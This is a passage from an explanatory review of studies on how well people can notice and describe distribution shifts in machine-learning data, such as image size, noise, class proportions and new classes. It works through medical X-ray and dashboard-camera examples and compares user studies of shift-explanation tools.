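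- **Sharpened copies.** They used software to make higher-resolution copies of DataComp images without changing what the images showed. A network learned to tell copies from originals with 95% accuracy.

They also used software to group the images by content, without giving it the source collections. The software used features from DINOv2, a network that learns general visual features without labels. Its groups matched the three collections for only 46.95% of the images. That is close to the volunteers' 45.4%, but Saleknia and Sabokrou say the similarity is probably a coincidence.

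These controls show that networks use image size as a cue, but not how much of the original 84.7% depends on it. In the textures, size was almost the only cue available. Shrinking an image to 112 by 112 pixels also removes real detail, and accuracy after shrinking was still 68% to 72%, more than twice the rate for guessing. Liu and He had similarly reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels, and their network, trained on far more images, scored 78.4%. The residual images also contain content, because the detail lost in resizing includes the edges and textures of objects.

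The grouping result has a different weakness, which is that the software groups images by whatever content varies most, and that may not be what separates the collections. Saleknia and Sabokrou also trained a simple classifier on the same DINOv2 features, using the collection labels, and it scored 66.9%. Some of that may again come from image size, since the same kind of classifier could tell the sharpened copies from their originals 76.6% of the time. It is still unclear how much content contributes.

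The sharpened copies are the most instructive case for a monitoring team. Suppose a hospital's image archive starts exporting X-rays at a different size, and the monitoring software raises an alarm. The alarm is correct, but the patients, diseases and scanner haven't changed. An engineer who studies what the X-rays show won't find the cause, especially if the page displaying them scales every image to the same thumbnail size.

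Image size is easy to see if the page preserves it. Saleknia and Sabokrou print nine images at their relative sizes, next to a chart of the typical sizes in each collection, and say that this makes the collections almost trivial to tell apart, but they didn't test this on people. Liu and He's volunteers made little use of size. Two named high resolution as a sign of YFCC and one named low resolution as a sign of CC, but none mentioned size for DataComp, the main source of very small images.

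The volunteers' most popular cue may have pointed to the wrong collection. Six volunteers had named people as a mark of YFCC. But when Saleknia and Sabokrou analyzed the images that the software had grouped correctly, 86% of those from CC fell under the theme of people, indoor scenes and clothing, compared with 11% of those from YFCC. This is only weak evidence, because the correctly grouped images are a selected subset.

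There is less evidence on compression. Liu and He suspected that their network might be detecting differences in JPEG quality, so they altered the colours, added noise or blurred the images to hide them. The network still scored between 75% and 81%. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite research showing that general-purpose vision networks detect JPEG compression and the camera model. None of these studies tested whether people notice compression. Heavy JPEG compression leaves blocks that a viewer should see in a single image, but mild compression may be invisible.

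### Fine texture

People miss some differences even when they know which two sources they are comparing. In the user study in *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024), 19 graduate students with machine learning experience judged 32 pairs of images in each of three tasks. They used large 4K monitors and could zoom in.

In one task, the students saw pairs of images, one from DiT-XL/2 and one from U-ViT-H/2, two image generators that score almost the same on a standard measure of quality. They had to pick the DiT-XL/2 image in each pair. Even with reference images from both generators, they did little better than guessing. Three neural networks trained to tell the generators apart scored between 86% and 99.7%.

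Another task used the smallest and largest generators in the EDM2 family, which differ noticeably on the same measure of quality. Two of the three networks scored close to chance, and the students did about as well as the networks. The comparison is a little uneven because in this task the students were instead asked which image was of higher quality. If the larger generator usually makes better images, the students could rely on a general sense of quality without learning anything about either generator. Even so, the two tasks show that a network's accuracy is a poor guide to how visible a difference is to people.

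The researchers looked for the networks' cues in a related task, telling real photographs from images generated by U-ViT-H/2. The students also did much worse than the networks on this task. The networks reached 99.8% accuracy using only a patch of 16 by 16 pixels from the centre of each image. They also did well when the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and left only fine detail, and did poorly only when nothing but the coarsest shapes remained. The cue is therefore in the texture throughout the image. A new scanner, or new processing software on an old one, could plausibly leave a similar trace on every X-ray without changing anything the engineer can see.

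### Noise

Noticing that an image is damaged is a different ability from recognising what it shows. Torralba's participants could name a kitchen at 32 by 32 pixels, but they didn't have to say whether the picture looked degraded. Searston and colleagues cite another study in which fingerprint experts matched prints through artificial noise, which also measures recognition. They also cite Morrone, Burr and Ross (1983), who found that adding noise to a blocky, low-resolution picture can make its subject easier to recognise, even though the noise damages the picture further.

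An engineer monitoring a model needs to notice when an image is damaged, as well as recognize what it shows. A radiologist who can still read a grainy X-ray easily may not think the grain is worth reporting, even if it causes the classifier to make errors.

Whether people notice noise presumably depends on its strength. Rabanser and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100 to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, the weakest noise changes most pixels by less than 1% of the range. A viewer would almost certainly miss it, and the best detector rarely found it either.

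A person glancing at a few images may well detect strong noise more reliably than a statistical test. Noise with a standard deviation of 100 would cover a picture in heavy grain, which a viewer should see in the first noisy image. Rabanser and colleagues' detector found this shift in only 17% of tests with ten target images and 63% of tests with 100. Those figures include tests in which only one image in ten was noisy, and they didn't run the same tests on people.

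### Class proportions

A change in class proportions can't show in a single image. Suppose pneumonia falls from 10% of the hospital's X-rays to 5% in the summer. The engineer looks at 20 random X-rays with a radiologist who diagnoses every one correctly. If p is the share of patients with pneumonia, the probability of seeing at most one case is

P(0 or 1) = (1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹

The probability of seeing one case or none is 0.39 before the fall and 0.74 after it, so this result is only 1.9 times as likely after the fall. If the engineer had thought a fall and no change equally likely, the result would raise the probability of a fall to 65%. To tell a rate of 10% from one of 5% with a 5% risk of error either way, they would need about 290 random X-rays.

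Large changes are much easier to see. If pneumonia rose from 10% to 50%, the engineer could treat six or more cases in 20 as evidence of a rise. That rule would be wrong about 1% of the time if nothing had changed and about 2% of the time if the rise had happened.

Flagged images are different because the algorithm doesn't choose them at random. Suppose pneumonia doubles from 10% to 20% while the images within each group stay the same. The density ratio is then 2 for patients with pneumonia and 0.89 for everyone else. If the algorithm could recognise pneumonia perfectly, it would rank all the pneumonia cases first, and all twenty flagged X-rays would show the disease. The same would happen if pneumonia rose only to 12%, so people could tell from the flagged X-rays which class had grown, but not by how much.

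A page full of pneumonia X-rays could also mean that X-rays of pneumonia patients now look different, as happened with the handwritten sixes. To tell these explanations apart, the engineer needs a random sample to estimate the proportion of pneumonia cases and some older pneumonia images for comparison. It is even harder to notice that a class has become rarer, as with the closed children's ward.

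### Who or what is in the picture

Some changes of subject are obvious. An adult's chest X-ray looks different from a child's. Hats and facial hair, two of the changes in the face study by Olson and colleagues, are visible in a single photograph. The viewer's main problem is again to judge how common such attributes have become.

Networks can detect other attributes from traces that experts cannot see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. An earlier version of the paper, *Reading Race* (2021), reports high performance across several types of scan, even when the researchers cropped the images, added noise or degraded them in other ways. According to the paper, clinical experts can't do the same, and these images contain no known sign of race that would be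 obvious to them.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* discusses that result and similar ones. Networks can predict a person's age, sex, smoking status and blood pressure from photographs of the retina. They can also use knee X-rays to predict how much pain a patient reports.

If the hospital started serving a new district and the racial make-up of its patients changed, a domain classifier might detect the change and use it to rank the X-rays. The engineer and the radiologist would see twenty ordinary chest X-rays. They could find the cause only in patient records, and only if the hospital records race. *Reading Race* similarly warns that radiologists couldn't tell from the images if a model used race to misdiagnose Black patients.

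### Visibility by type of shift

| Change | Where a person can see it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New class | One image, if the viewer knows the labels and can recognise the class | Indirect: people named scenes at 32 by 32 pixels, in an experiment that Searston and colleagues describe |
| Clear change of style or subject, such as white backgrounds | Sometimes one image, more often a comparison of sets | Liu and He: 45.4% correct on single images, against 33.3% for guessing |
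| Slight change of style, such as the MNIST sixes | Averages over many images | Inspection by Rabanser and colleagues, without participants |
| Image size | One image at its original size; nowhere if the page scales all images alike | An illustration by Saleknia and Sabokrou, without participants |
| Heavy noise or compression | Probably one image | No test on people in these studies |
| Slight noise or compression | Probably nowhere | No test on people in these studies |
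| Fine texture, such as that of two similar image generators | Nowhere, even with reference images | Near-chance scores in *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* |
| Class proportions | Random samples only: about 290 images to tell 10% from 5% | Calculation, assuming that the viewer classifies every image correctly |
| Obvious attributes, such as hats or a patient's age group | One image for the attribute, a random sample for how common it is | Partly from the cues that volunteers named to Liu and He |
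| Race in medical images | Nowhere, even for experts | Gichoya and colleagues |

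## Studies in which people named the shift

Three studies come close to testing the engineer's task of putting the change into words. They differed in their inputs (face photographs, short texts and simulated robots) and in how people answered (by free description, by a choice between two types of shift and from a list of possible causes). People's scores depended heavily on the answer format.

### Free description

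Olson and colleagues recruited 60 adults, with an average age of 24, through university mailing lists. Seven had never taken a computer science class, and 11 had taken one in artificial intelligence. After a video tutorial with pictures of flowers, the participants worked alone online on two tasks, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each. Each task had 5,000 source faces and 10,000 target faces, and 1,000 of the target faces came from a set with a shift. The shift consisted of glasses, smiles and neckties in one task, and hats and facial hair in the other. For each task, participants wrote down up to five differences.

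Everyone worked with the same density-ratio scores, which the interface called "suspicion scores". The researchers varied two other things:

- **Browsing.** In the nearest-neighbour version, participants picked a face from a list sorted by score and saw similar source faces on one side and similar target faces on the other. In the cluster version, they started from ten groups of similar target faces and compared one group at a time with the closest source faces. Each person used one version for each task.
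- **Similarity.** For half of the participants, the software judged which faces were similar from the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet. For the other half, it used the features that the density-ratio network had learned.

This left 15 people for each combination in each task. The table gives the number who found each change.

| Change | Neighbours, ImageNet | Clusters, ImageNet | Neighbours, density ratio | Clusters, density ratio | Total of 60 |
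|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hats | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 58 |
| Smiles | 6 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 33 |
| Glasses | 4 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 26 |
| Facial hair | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 15 |
| Neckties | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

Each of these attributes is visible in a single photograph, so visibility alone doesn't explain why nearly everyone found the hats and so few found the neckties. Neckties may have been rarer among the 1,000 shifted faces, but the paper doesn't give counts by attribute.

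Whether people identified the shift also depended on what the page showed next to a flagged face. Both nearest-neighbour groups started from the same ranked list, but 13 of 15 people found the smiles with density-ratio features, compared with 6 of 15 with ImageNet features. In the group shown density-ratio clusters, 11 of 15 people found the glasses. Those clusters happened to put all the target faces with sunglasses into one view, which no other version did.

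Participants also reported many differences that weren't real:

| Version | Glasses, smiles, neckties: precision | Recall | False reports | Hats, facial hair: precision | Recall | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.29 | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Clusters, ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.27 | 1.80 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Neighbours, density ratio | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
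| Clusters, density ratio | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1.47 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.40 |

Olson and colleagues report a "false positive rate", but several values exceed 1, so they must be average numbers of false reports per person. Multiplying each by 15 gives a total of 149 false reports, against 141 correct ones, so slightly more than half of the differences people reported didn't exist. People using the nearest-neighbour version made 78 correct and 58 false reports, and people using the cluster version made 63 correct and 91 false ones. Olson and colleagues think the selected face helped because people could compare everything else with it. Without it, they had to compare all the faces in a cluster with each other and with the source faces.

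The paper overstates the precision gain from the nearest-neighbour version in the task with glasses, smiles and neckties. It reports a gain of "at least 0.37", but the gain was 0.37 with density-ratio features (0.85 against 0.48) and only 0.07 with ImageNet features (0.42 against 0.35). Its claim of a 0.13 gain for hats and facial hair holds for both types of features.

The differences between versions are also less certain than the paper's conclusion suggests. Olson and colleagues ran 30 one-tailed tests, six for each attribute, and six gave p-values below 0.05. The smallest were about 0.01, but a strict correction for 30 tests would require about 0.0017. So the study gives good evidence that people miss changes and report false ones, but weaker evidence about which version works best.

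It's harder to say how much the images contributed to the participants' success. They found 47% of the real changes, giving an average of 2.4 answers per task. Picking 2.4 attributes at random from CelebA's list of 40 would find about 6%, but that baseline is too low, because most people asked how two sets of faces might differ would think of hats, glasses and beards without seeing any images.

A trial with no shift would have given a better baseline, but Olson and colleagues left that for future work. Their data may contain a partial substitute, because every participant also did a task in which hats weren't part of the shift. If many people also reported hats there, the score of 58 out of 60 would be much less impressive. The paper gives the number of false reports but not what they were.

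### A choice between two types

Song and colleagues asked 24 people to name both the type of shift and its content, and the participants did far better on the type. The group consisted of 20 graduate students, three professional developers and a data scientist. All had basic knowledge of machine learning, but 19 had only a year's experience with language processing.

The study compared two versions of DeepLens. Both flagged texts on which the model had low confidence and listed flagged and unflagged texts in separate tables that people could sort, filter and search. The full version also grouped similar flagged texts, showed each group's ten most frequent words and highlighted important words in individual texts. Each participant had 20 minutes with each version, on different tasks, and six people did each task with each version.

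In the table, "reduced" means the version without groups and highlighting.

| The model's job | Source texts | Target texts | Type of shift | Right type, reduced / full | New kinds of text found, reduced / full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify encyclopedia entries | Four topics | Ten other topics | Semantic | 5 of 6 / 6 of 6 | 2.3 / 7 of 10 |
| Judge whether reviews are positive | Film reviews | Business reviews | Background | 5 of 6 / 6 of 6 | 1 / 1.7 of 2 |
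| Recognise emotions | Sadness and fear | Four other emotions | Semantic | 6 of 6 / 6 of 6 | 1.2 / 3.5 of 4 |
| Detect fake news | Stories from PolitiFact | Stories about COVID-19 and entertainment | Background | 6 of 6 / 6 of 6 | 0.5 / 2 of 2 |

With the reduced version, 22 of 24 people named the right type, and all 24 did so with the full one. Guessing would produce 22 or more correct answers only about twice in 100,000 attempts, so participants had clearly noticed something. But the question was easy, because guessing would be right about half the time, and a person who sees a restaurant review among film reviews can answer "background shift" without working out what else is new.

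The fake-news task shows that a person may name the right type of shift without understanding much about it. With the reduced version, all six people correctly answered "background shift", but three of them found none of the new kinds of text and the other three found only one each. Likewise, an engineer who correctly answers "semantic shift" at the hospital may not know that the new patients have tuberculosis.

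Song and colleagues also made the choice simpler than a real one by giving each task a single correct type. Participants didn't have to consider whether nothing had changed, whether only the class proportions had changed, or whether several things had changed at once. Roschewitz and colleagues tested their algorithm on combined changes in disease prevalence and in the images. With 1,000 target images, it identified the right combination 85% of the time, compared with 95% for prevalence changes alone. None of the studies in which people named a shift tested them on such combinations.

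People found far fewer of the new kinds of text without the added views. Across the four tasks, they found an average of 1.25 kinds with the reduced version and 3.54 with the full one, out of an average of 4.5. On the encyclopedia entries, the weakest person with the full version found four of the ten new topics, as many as the best person with the reduced version. People also reported an average of 1.64 wrong kinds with the reduced version, compared with 0.52 with the full one. Those using the reduced version therefore reported more wrong kinds than right ones, much as Olson and colleagues' participants reported more false differences than real ones. They still rated their confidence at 5.04 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.17 with the full version.

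Some of the improvement reflects the software's work more than the participants' understanding. In the paper's worked example, the software groups the flagged texts and summarises them with the words "players", "game" and "team", so the user only has to conclude that the new topic is sports. Nineteen of the 24 participants started from the keywords. With the reduced version, people usually started from a text picked at random.

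The reduced version still gave people some help by selecting the texts and showing flagged and unflagged ones together, so people given only two folders of documents might do worse. Song and colleagues also point out that they removed the groups and the highlighting together, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

### A list of possible causes

In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) asked people to explain why a robot had failed. In their example, a robot trained only with ceramic and metal mugs crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner has to identify the shift from this single failure, without a page of flagged examples, and may blame the mug's position or the coffee table instead.

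The researchers used three simulated environments. In a simple navigation task, an agent moved towards a coloured goal. In Minigrid, it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In VIMA, a robot arm had to place one object on another, with 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours. In each test, the researchers changed an object's colour or shape, added a distracting object, or changed something that wasn't on the list of answers, such as an object's location.

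Twenty people, only 10% of whom had worked with machine learning, each did 12 tasks. In each task, they watched the robot fail and chose the objects and properties they thought had caused the failure. They could choose one, several or none, and "none" was the right answer when the cause wasn't on the list. They then watched a *counterfactual demonstration*, in which the robot succeeded in an edited version of the same scene, and answered again. For example, if the robot succeeds once the mug is ceramic, the mug's material probably caused the failure.

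To find the edit, the software compares the robot's actions with those of someone who does the task correctly. If aₜ is the robot's action at step t in the edited scene and hₜ is the correct action, the software looks for the smallest number of changed properties such that

|aₜ − hₜ| < ε at every step t

where ε is a small tolerance. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the correct actions themselves. In real use, they would ask the robot's owner for a demonstration.

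People were significantly more accurate after they had seen the counterfactual demonstration (p < .001 in all three environments). The gain was largest in VIMA, which had the most possible answers. Peng and colleagues plot these accuracies in a chart but don't give the percentages in the text. On a separate question, they report that when a change mattered for the task, such as a red object where the instructions called for a blue one, people recognised this 79% of the time.

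The researchers had first run a pilot without counterfactuals, in which five people each did five VIMA tasks. None did better than chance at choosing the right set of properties. Two chose too many because they didn't know which properties would affect the robot. The other three chose too few. For instance, when told to put an object on a blue pan, they selected the pan's colour but didn't consider that its shape could also vary. The researchers asked which properties mattered for the task, which isn't quite the same as asking what had changed.

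Several features of the main experiment make the benefit of counterfactuals hard to judge:

- **Order.** Peng and colleagues call the design "between-subject", but according to their description, everyone answered first without the counterfactual and then with it. Some people might have improved simply because they had a second attempt.
- **The hint.** A counterfactual demonstration comes close to revealing the answer, since it shows the scene with the suspected property changed. People still had to notice the edit and accept it as the explanation.
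- **Scoring.** For a changed object, an answer counted as correct if it included the right object and property. The published rule doesn't mention a penalty for wrong additions, so someone who selected everything on the list could have scored 8 out of 12, failing only when the cause wasn't on the list.
- **Statistics.** The researchers used a chi-squared test, which assumes independent answers, but each person answered many times. The true p-values are probably larger than the reported ones.

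The baseline may also have been unusually hard. The procedure as described doesn't include showing participants the scenes the robot was trained on. If participants didn't see those scenes, they had to guess what was new, whereas the engineer at the hospital can look up last year's X-rays.

### Reasons for a single odd image

In two other studies, people had to say why a single image looked unusual. The engineer does this with each flagged X-ray before looking for something the X-rays have in common.

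For *Toward a Taxonomy and Computational Models of Abnormalities in Images* (2015), Saleh, Elgammal and colleagues collected 1,001 strange photographs, partly by searching the web for phrases such as "weird living room". They asked four people to say in their own words what was abnormal about different sets of these images, and condensed the answers into 21 reasons, including a missing part, an unexpected event and a strange material. Sixty crowd workers then chose from these reasons, with six workers judging each image. They could choose several reasons, write their own or answer that the image looked abnormal but they couldn't name the reason.

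That last option is especially relevant to shift identification, because a person may well see that an X-ray is odd without being able to say why. The published account doesn't include how often people chose it. The study also couldn't measure how often people's reasons were right, because nobody had created the oddities deliberately, so there was no correct answer to compare them with. Saleh and colleagues used the answers to group the reasons into three families, concerning the object, its context or the whole scene.

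None of the 21 reasons concerns blur, lighting or resolution. The researchers had already removed very low-quality images, so their four volunteers had little reason to mention such problems. An engineer using this list could report a strangely shaped object but not a change in image quality.

*Perspective* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that shows a person an image next to others for comparison and asks how typical that image is of its class. Six of the researchers examined 46 atypical images and listed 20 reasons why an image might be atypical. Some concern the content, such as an object in an unusual setting, and others concern image quality, the visibility of the object or how someone made the picture. The researchers added a few reasons that they hadn't seen in the sample, to make the list complete.

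The researchers applied a list of 20 reasons an image can be atypical to 220 atypical images. They found that 60% showed the object in an unusual setting and 36% used an unusual medium, such as a photograph of a photograph. Only 5% were blurry compared with others in their class, and 3% were too dark. The percentages for all 20 reasons add up to 258%, so the average image had about 2.6 reasons. The researchers gave five reasons for one image, in which a bird appears in a printed photograph that someone is holding, half hidden behind two children. If such an image appeared on a monitoring page, a viewer could describe it accurately and still pick a feature unrelated to the shift.

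Sharifi Noorian and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 200 crowd workers each judged three typical and three atypical images. Different groups saw different comparison images: random ones from the same class, a representative selection, visually similar ones, or all three kinds. Using their own judgements as the standard, the researchers scored whether people correctly called an image typical or atypical, but not people's reasons. Their tests found no significant difference in precision or recall, although they write in their discussion that people did significantly better with representative and visually similar images. They suggest that six images per person were too few.

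### A new class or a new style

None of these studies asked people to look at a set of flagged images and say whether the change was a new class, a different style or a different resolution. A brief search of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, with one query limited to 2024 onwards, found none that did. The search could easily have missed experiments published only in medical or psychological journals.

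Some recent work comes close. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers on generated pictures in which a change such as snow or a cartoon style gets gradually stronger. In its user study, seven people checked 300 of the images, with two people looking at each. The paper reports how often the change was clearly identifiable at each strength:

| Strength of the change | Clearly identifiable |
|---|---|
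| 1.0 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 49% |
| 2.0 | 76% |
| 2.5 | 84% |

These people judged whether they could see the change clearly, which is easier than naming an unknown change. Even so, about three quarters of the images at the weakest strength didn't show it clearly. An engineer looking at a page of such images would have little evidence of what had changed, even if every image came from the shifted data.

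Comparing a flagged image with its nearest source images, as in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance*, might help a person tell a new class from a new style. An image from a new class should look unlike all of its neighbours, whereas an oddly written 5 can still resemble other 5s. The paper's examples make this plausible, but if the new class is tuberculosis, its X-rays may closely resemble the nearest X-rays of pneumonia, and an engineer might conclude that the appearance of pneumonia has changed.

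Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, offer a broader set of methods for explaining how two datasets differ. They argue that going through individual examples is impractical because a person can't easily combine them into a consistent explanation of a whole dataset. They support their methods with case studies on images, sound, heart signals and tables, but these don't measure how often a user who doesn't already know the difference would identify it correctly.

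### How the studies compare

| Study | What people had to say | Score from guessing | Participants | Share of examples showing the shift or oddity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | Up to five differences between two sets of faces | Undefined | 60, from university mailing lists | 10% of target images from the shifted set; purity of flagged images not reported |
| Song and colleagues, type | Semantic or background shift | 50% | 24, with basic knowledge of machine learning | Not stated in the main text |
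| Song and colleagues, content | Every new kind of text | Undefined | The same 24 | Not stated in the main text |
| Peng and colleagues | The object and property behind a failure, or "none" | About 33%, 20% or 11% for one random choice, depending on the environment | 20, few with experience of machine learning | Every test scene |
| Saleh and colleagues | Any of 21 reasons | No correct answer to score against | Four people, then 60 crowd workers | Every image, by selection |
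| Sharifi Noorian and colleagues | Typical or atypical, with reasons | 50% for the judgement; reasons not scored | 200 crowd workers | Half of the test images; 29.1% of images that the algorithm selected |

The guessing rates for the study by Peng and colleagues are based on the number of possible answers. VIMA has four objects with two properties each, which makes nine possible answers including "none". Minigrid has five possible answers, and the navigation task has three. A score of 40% would therefore be close to guessing in the navigation task but well above it in VIMA. These rates apply to people who choose one answer, and would be lower for a new object in VIMA, where a correct answer had to include all of the object's properties.

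The high scores mostly come from studies that gave people a lot of help, either by limiting the possible answers or by summarising the examples. With the reduced version of DeepLens, 92% of people chose the right type of shift, but they had only two options. When participants in that study had to list what was new, they found about 28% of it. Olson and colleagues' participants had no list of options and found 47% of the changes. Each face task had only two or three changes to find, while one of the text tasks had ten new topics, so we can't conclude from these scores that faces are easier than text.

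Hardly any of the participants were in the engineer's position. Song and colleagues' programmers were closest in background, but they hadn't built the models or collected the data. Someone who knows the source data well might spot a change faster, and might also remember that the hospital has just replaced a scanner. But in all three direct tests an experimenter asked the participants to find a problem, and those in the face and text studies had up to 20 minutes for each task. An engineer who deals with several alarms a day may not have that much time or know whether there is a problem to find.

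The studies also provide little information about purity. In separate trials on 80 shifts, Olson and colleagues' score had an average AUROC of 0.80. If it did equally well in the user study, and if the scores of shifted and unshifted faces were normally distributed with equal variance, about two thirds of the 100 highest-ranked faces would have come from the shifted set. Song and colleagues flagged texts by low confidence, which Arora and colleagues had found to be only slightly better than guessing at telling film reviews from business reviews. If the target data in that task were a mixture of film and business reviews, the flagged texts would have been a mixture too.

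Sharifi Noorian and colleagues measured the purity of their selection, meaning the share of selected images that really were atypical. It was 29.1% when they combined two methods designed to find atypical images, against 25.1% and 22.0% for the methods on their own. At 29.1%, a page of twenty images would include about six atypical ones, and those six could all be atypical for different reasons. None of the studies varied only purity, so they can't show how many irrelevant images it takes before people stop noticing the relevant ones.

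## Why people settle on wrong explanations

Participants in a study by Olson and colleagues reported more false differences between two sets of faces than real ones, even though the real ones were visible in single photographs. Breaking the task into steps helps show how people arrive at false explanations. Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues derived a framework for how data scientists work out what a model has learned in *What Did My AI Learn?* *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the framework's four steps: collecting examples and the model's outputs, sorting them into schemas (provisional groups), forming hypotheses and assessing those hypotheses.

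Suppose a company runs a model that finds stop signs in dashboard camera photographs, and a monitoring alarm goes off in December. An engineer looks at twenty flagged photographs and notices some white roads. They sort the photographs into snowy and snow-free ones and conclude that snow has become more common. They should then test this on other photographs, but they can't if the monitoring page shows only flagged ones.

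People may also form a hypothesis early. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, interviewed practitioners about how they look for faults in image classifiers. The practitioners typically formed a hypothesis from a single image and then tested it on more images.

### Where the reasoning fails

Several properties may change together, as when December brings both snow and early dusk. Suppose 16 of the 20 flagged photographs show snow, 15 show dusk and 13 show both. The page supports either explanation about equally, and the engineer will probably name the snow because it is more striking. Only photographs with just one of the properties help distinguish the explanations, and this page has only three of snow in daylight and two of dusk without snow.

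The ranking may also favour one small subgroup. Suppose the cars start working in a farming district. Country roads rise from 10% to 40% of the photographs, and 2% of the new photographs show a tractor, while none of the source photographs do. A good density-ratio score ranks the tractor photographs first, and 1,000 new photographs contain about twenty of them, enough to fill the page. An engineer who reports "more tractors" has correctly described 2% of the new data but missed the larger shift to country roads.

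Viewers also need to know what normal data look like. If half of the flagged photographs show parked cars, that suggests a shift only if a smaller share of last year's photographs did. Viewers must also know how the software chose the examples. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), ten people tried a tool that collects reports of a model's failures, and one didn't realise that the reports covered only images the model had got wrong. That misunderstanding could easily make the model seem much worse than it is.

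Finally, some patterns arise by chance. If a property appears in 10% of all photographs, a random sample of twenty will include five or more with that property about 4% of the time. But viewers look for many properties at once, such as weather, traffic and road type. With 30 unrelated properties, each present in 10% of photographs, there is a 73% chance that at least one appears five or more times in the sample.

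Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured this problem with charts of synthetic data, so they knew which patterns were real. Over 60% of the insights participants reported were false. According to Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, the instructions had asked for "any reliable observations", so the participants presumably believed what they reported.

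### A test of 180 explanations

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often people form a correct explanation from twenty images. Participants explained a model's errors rather than a distribution shift. They looked at *slices*, groups of images on which the model makes many errors, and described the kind of image it fails on.

The model detected objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the researchers left its errors as they were instead of planting any. They picked five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and used three methods to produce four slices per object, 60 in all:

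- **DOMINO** groups similar images using features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and picks the groups where the model's predictions differ most from the correct labels.
- **PlaneSpot** groups images by the tested model's own features and confidence, and favours groups with many errors and a high error rate.
- **The baseline** picks random images that the model got wrong, without grouping them.

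Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning described 12 slices each, and three people saw each slice. They first looked at 40 random photographs of the object to see what normal data looked like. For each slice, they then saw the top 20 images, with the model's errors outlined in red. They wrote one description, marked the images that fitted it and rated how hard the slice was to describe. They didn't know which method had produced the slice.

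The researchers then checked the descriptions on other images by calculating

gap = accuracy on images of the object − accuracy on images that match the description

and counted a description as correct if the gap was at least 20 percentage points. To find matching images, they ranked photographs by CLIP's estimate of their similarity to the description, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. The people who did this didn't know which method lay behind the description or how often the model had failed on the images. For 44 of the 180 descriptions, they found fewer than 15 matching images, which left 136 to check.

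| Images shown | Correct descriptions | Images out of 20 that fitted the description, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot slices | 49% | 12.8 |
| DOMINO slices | 73% | 12.9 |
| All | 51% | 11.5 |

Of the 136 descriptions checked, 70 were correct. Depending on how many of the 44 unchecked descriptions were correct, the share correct among all 180 could be from 39% to 63%. Only the difference between DOMINO and random errors was statistically significant. The appendix gives group sizes that add up to 138 instead of 136, so at least one is wrong. Counts of 18 of 51, 20 of 41 and 32 of 44 would fit the published percentages and totals.

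Participants found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the images. But a good fit didn't make a description more likely to be correct. Among descriptions of the algorithms' slices, the correlation between the number of images a description fitted and its correctness was only 0.06. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall.

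Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms look for errors, and so pick out the failures within a group even if the model does no worse on that group than on other images. For example, suppose the model misses 25% of all giraffes, including 20 of the 80 that stand near a fence. Those 20 images are enough to fill a slice. "Giraffes near a fence" would fit every image in it but would be the wrong explanation, because the model misses giraffes just as often when there is no fence.

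People who saw the same slice also disagreed about it. Of the 40 slices from the two algorithms, 25% got equivalent descriptions from all three viewers (one showed broccoli on pizza), and 30% got three different descriptions. The scoring was lenient, since two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. Different descriptions can both be correct, because a model may fail on overlapping groups. But an engineer working alone won't find out whether colleagues would describe the slice differently.

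The 51% also depends on how the researchers chose images for the check. When they compared each group with all images of the object, instead of a sample picked by CLIP, only 37% of descriptions were correct. When they also changed how CLIP searched for matching images, 68% were correct. DOMINO ranked first and random errors last each time. The choice of images matters because CLIP tends to favour clear, typical views. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs.

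### What carries over to a distribution shift

The percentages don't apply to distribution shifts, because Johnson and colleagues counted a description as correct if the model did worse on the group it described. A description of a shift is correct if the property it names differs between source and target data, whether or not the model does worse. Identifying a shift may be easier because the engineer can compare the flagged photographs with source photographs. But the participants knew that each slice was supposed to show a single group, whereas a shift may involve several changes and a false alarm involves none.

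The finding about fit probably applies here too. Fit measures how common a property is among the flagged photographs, but the explanation is about how common it is in the source and target data as a whole. Suppose the monitor flags photographs on which the model has low confidence, and the model always has low confidence on snowy ones. The page will then be full of snowy photographs every winter, even if this winter has no more snow than the last one.

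Disagreement between viewers can be useful. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss several candidate explanations for the same slice. A monitoring team could have three people look at the page separately, then test every explanation they come up with.

### Cues that nobody has mentioned

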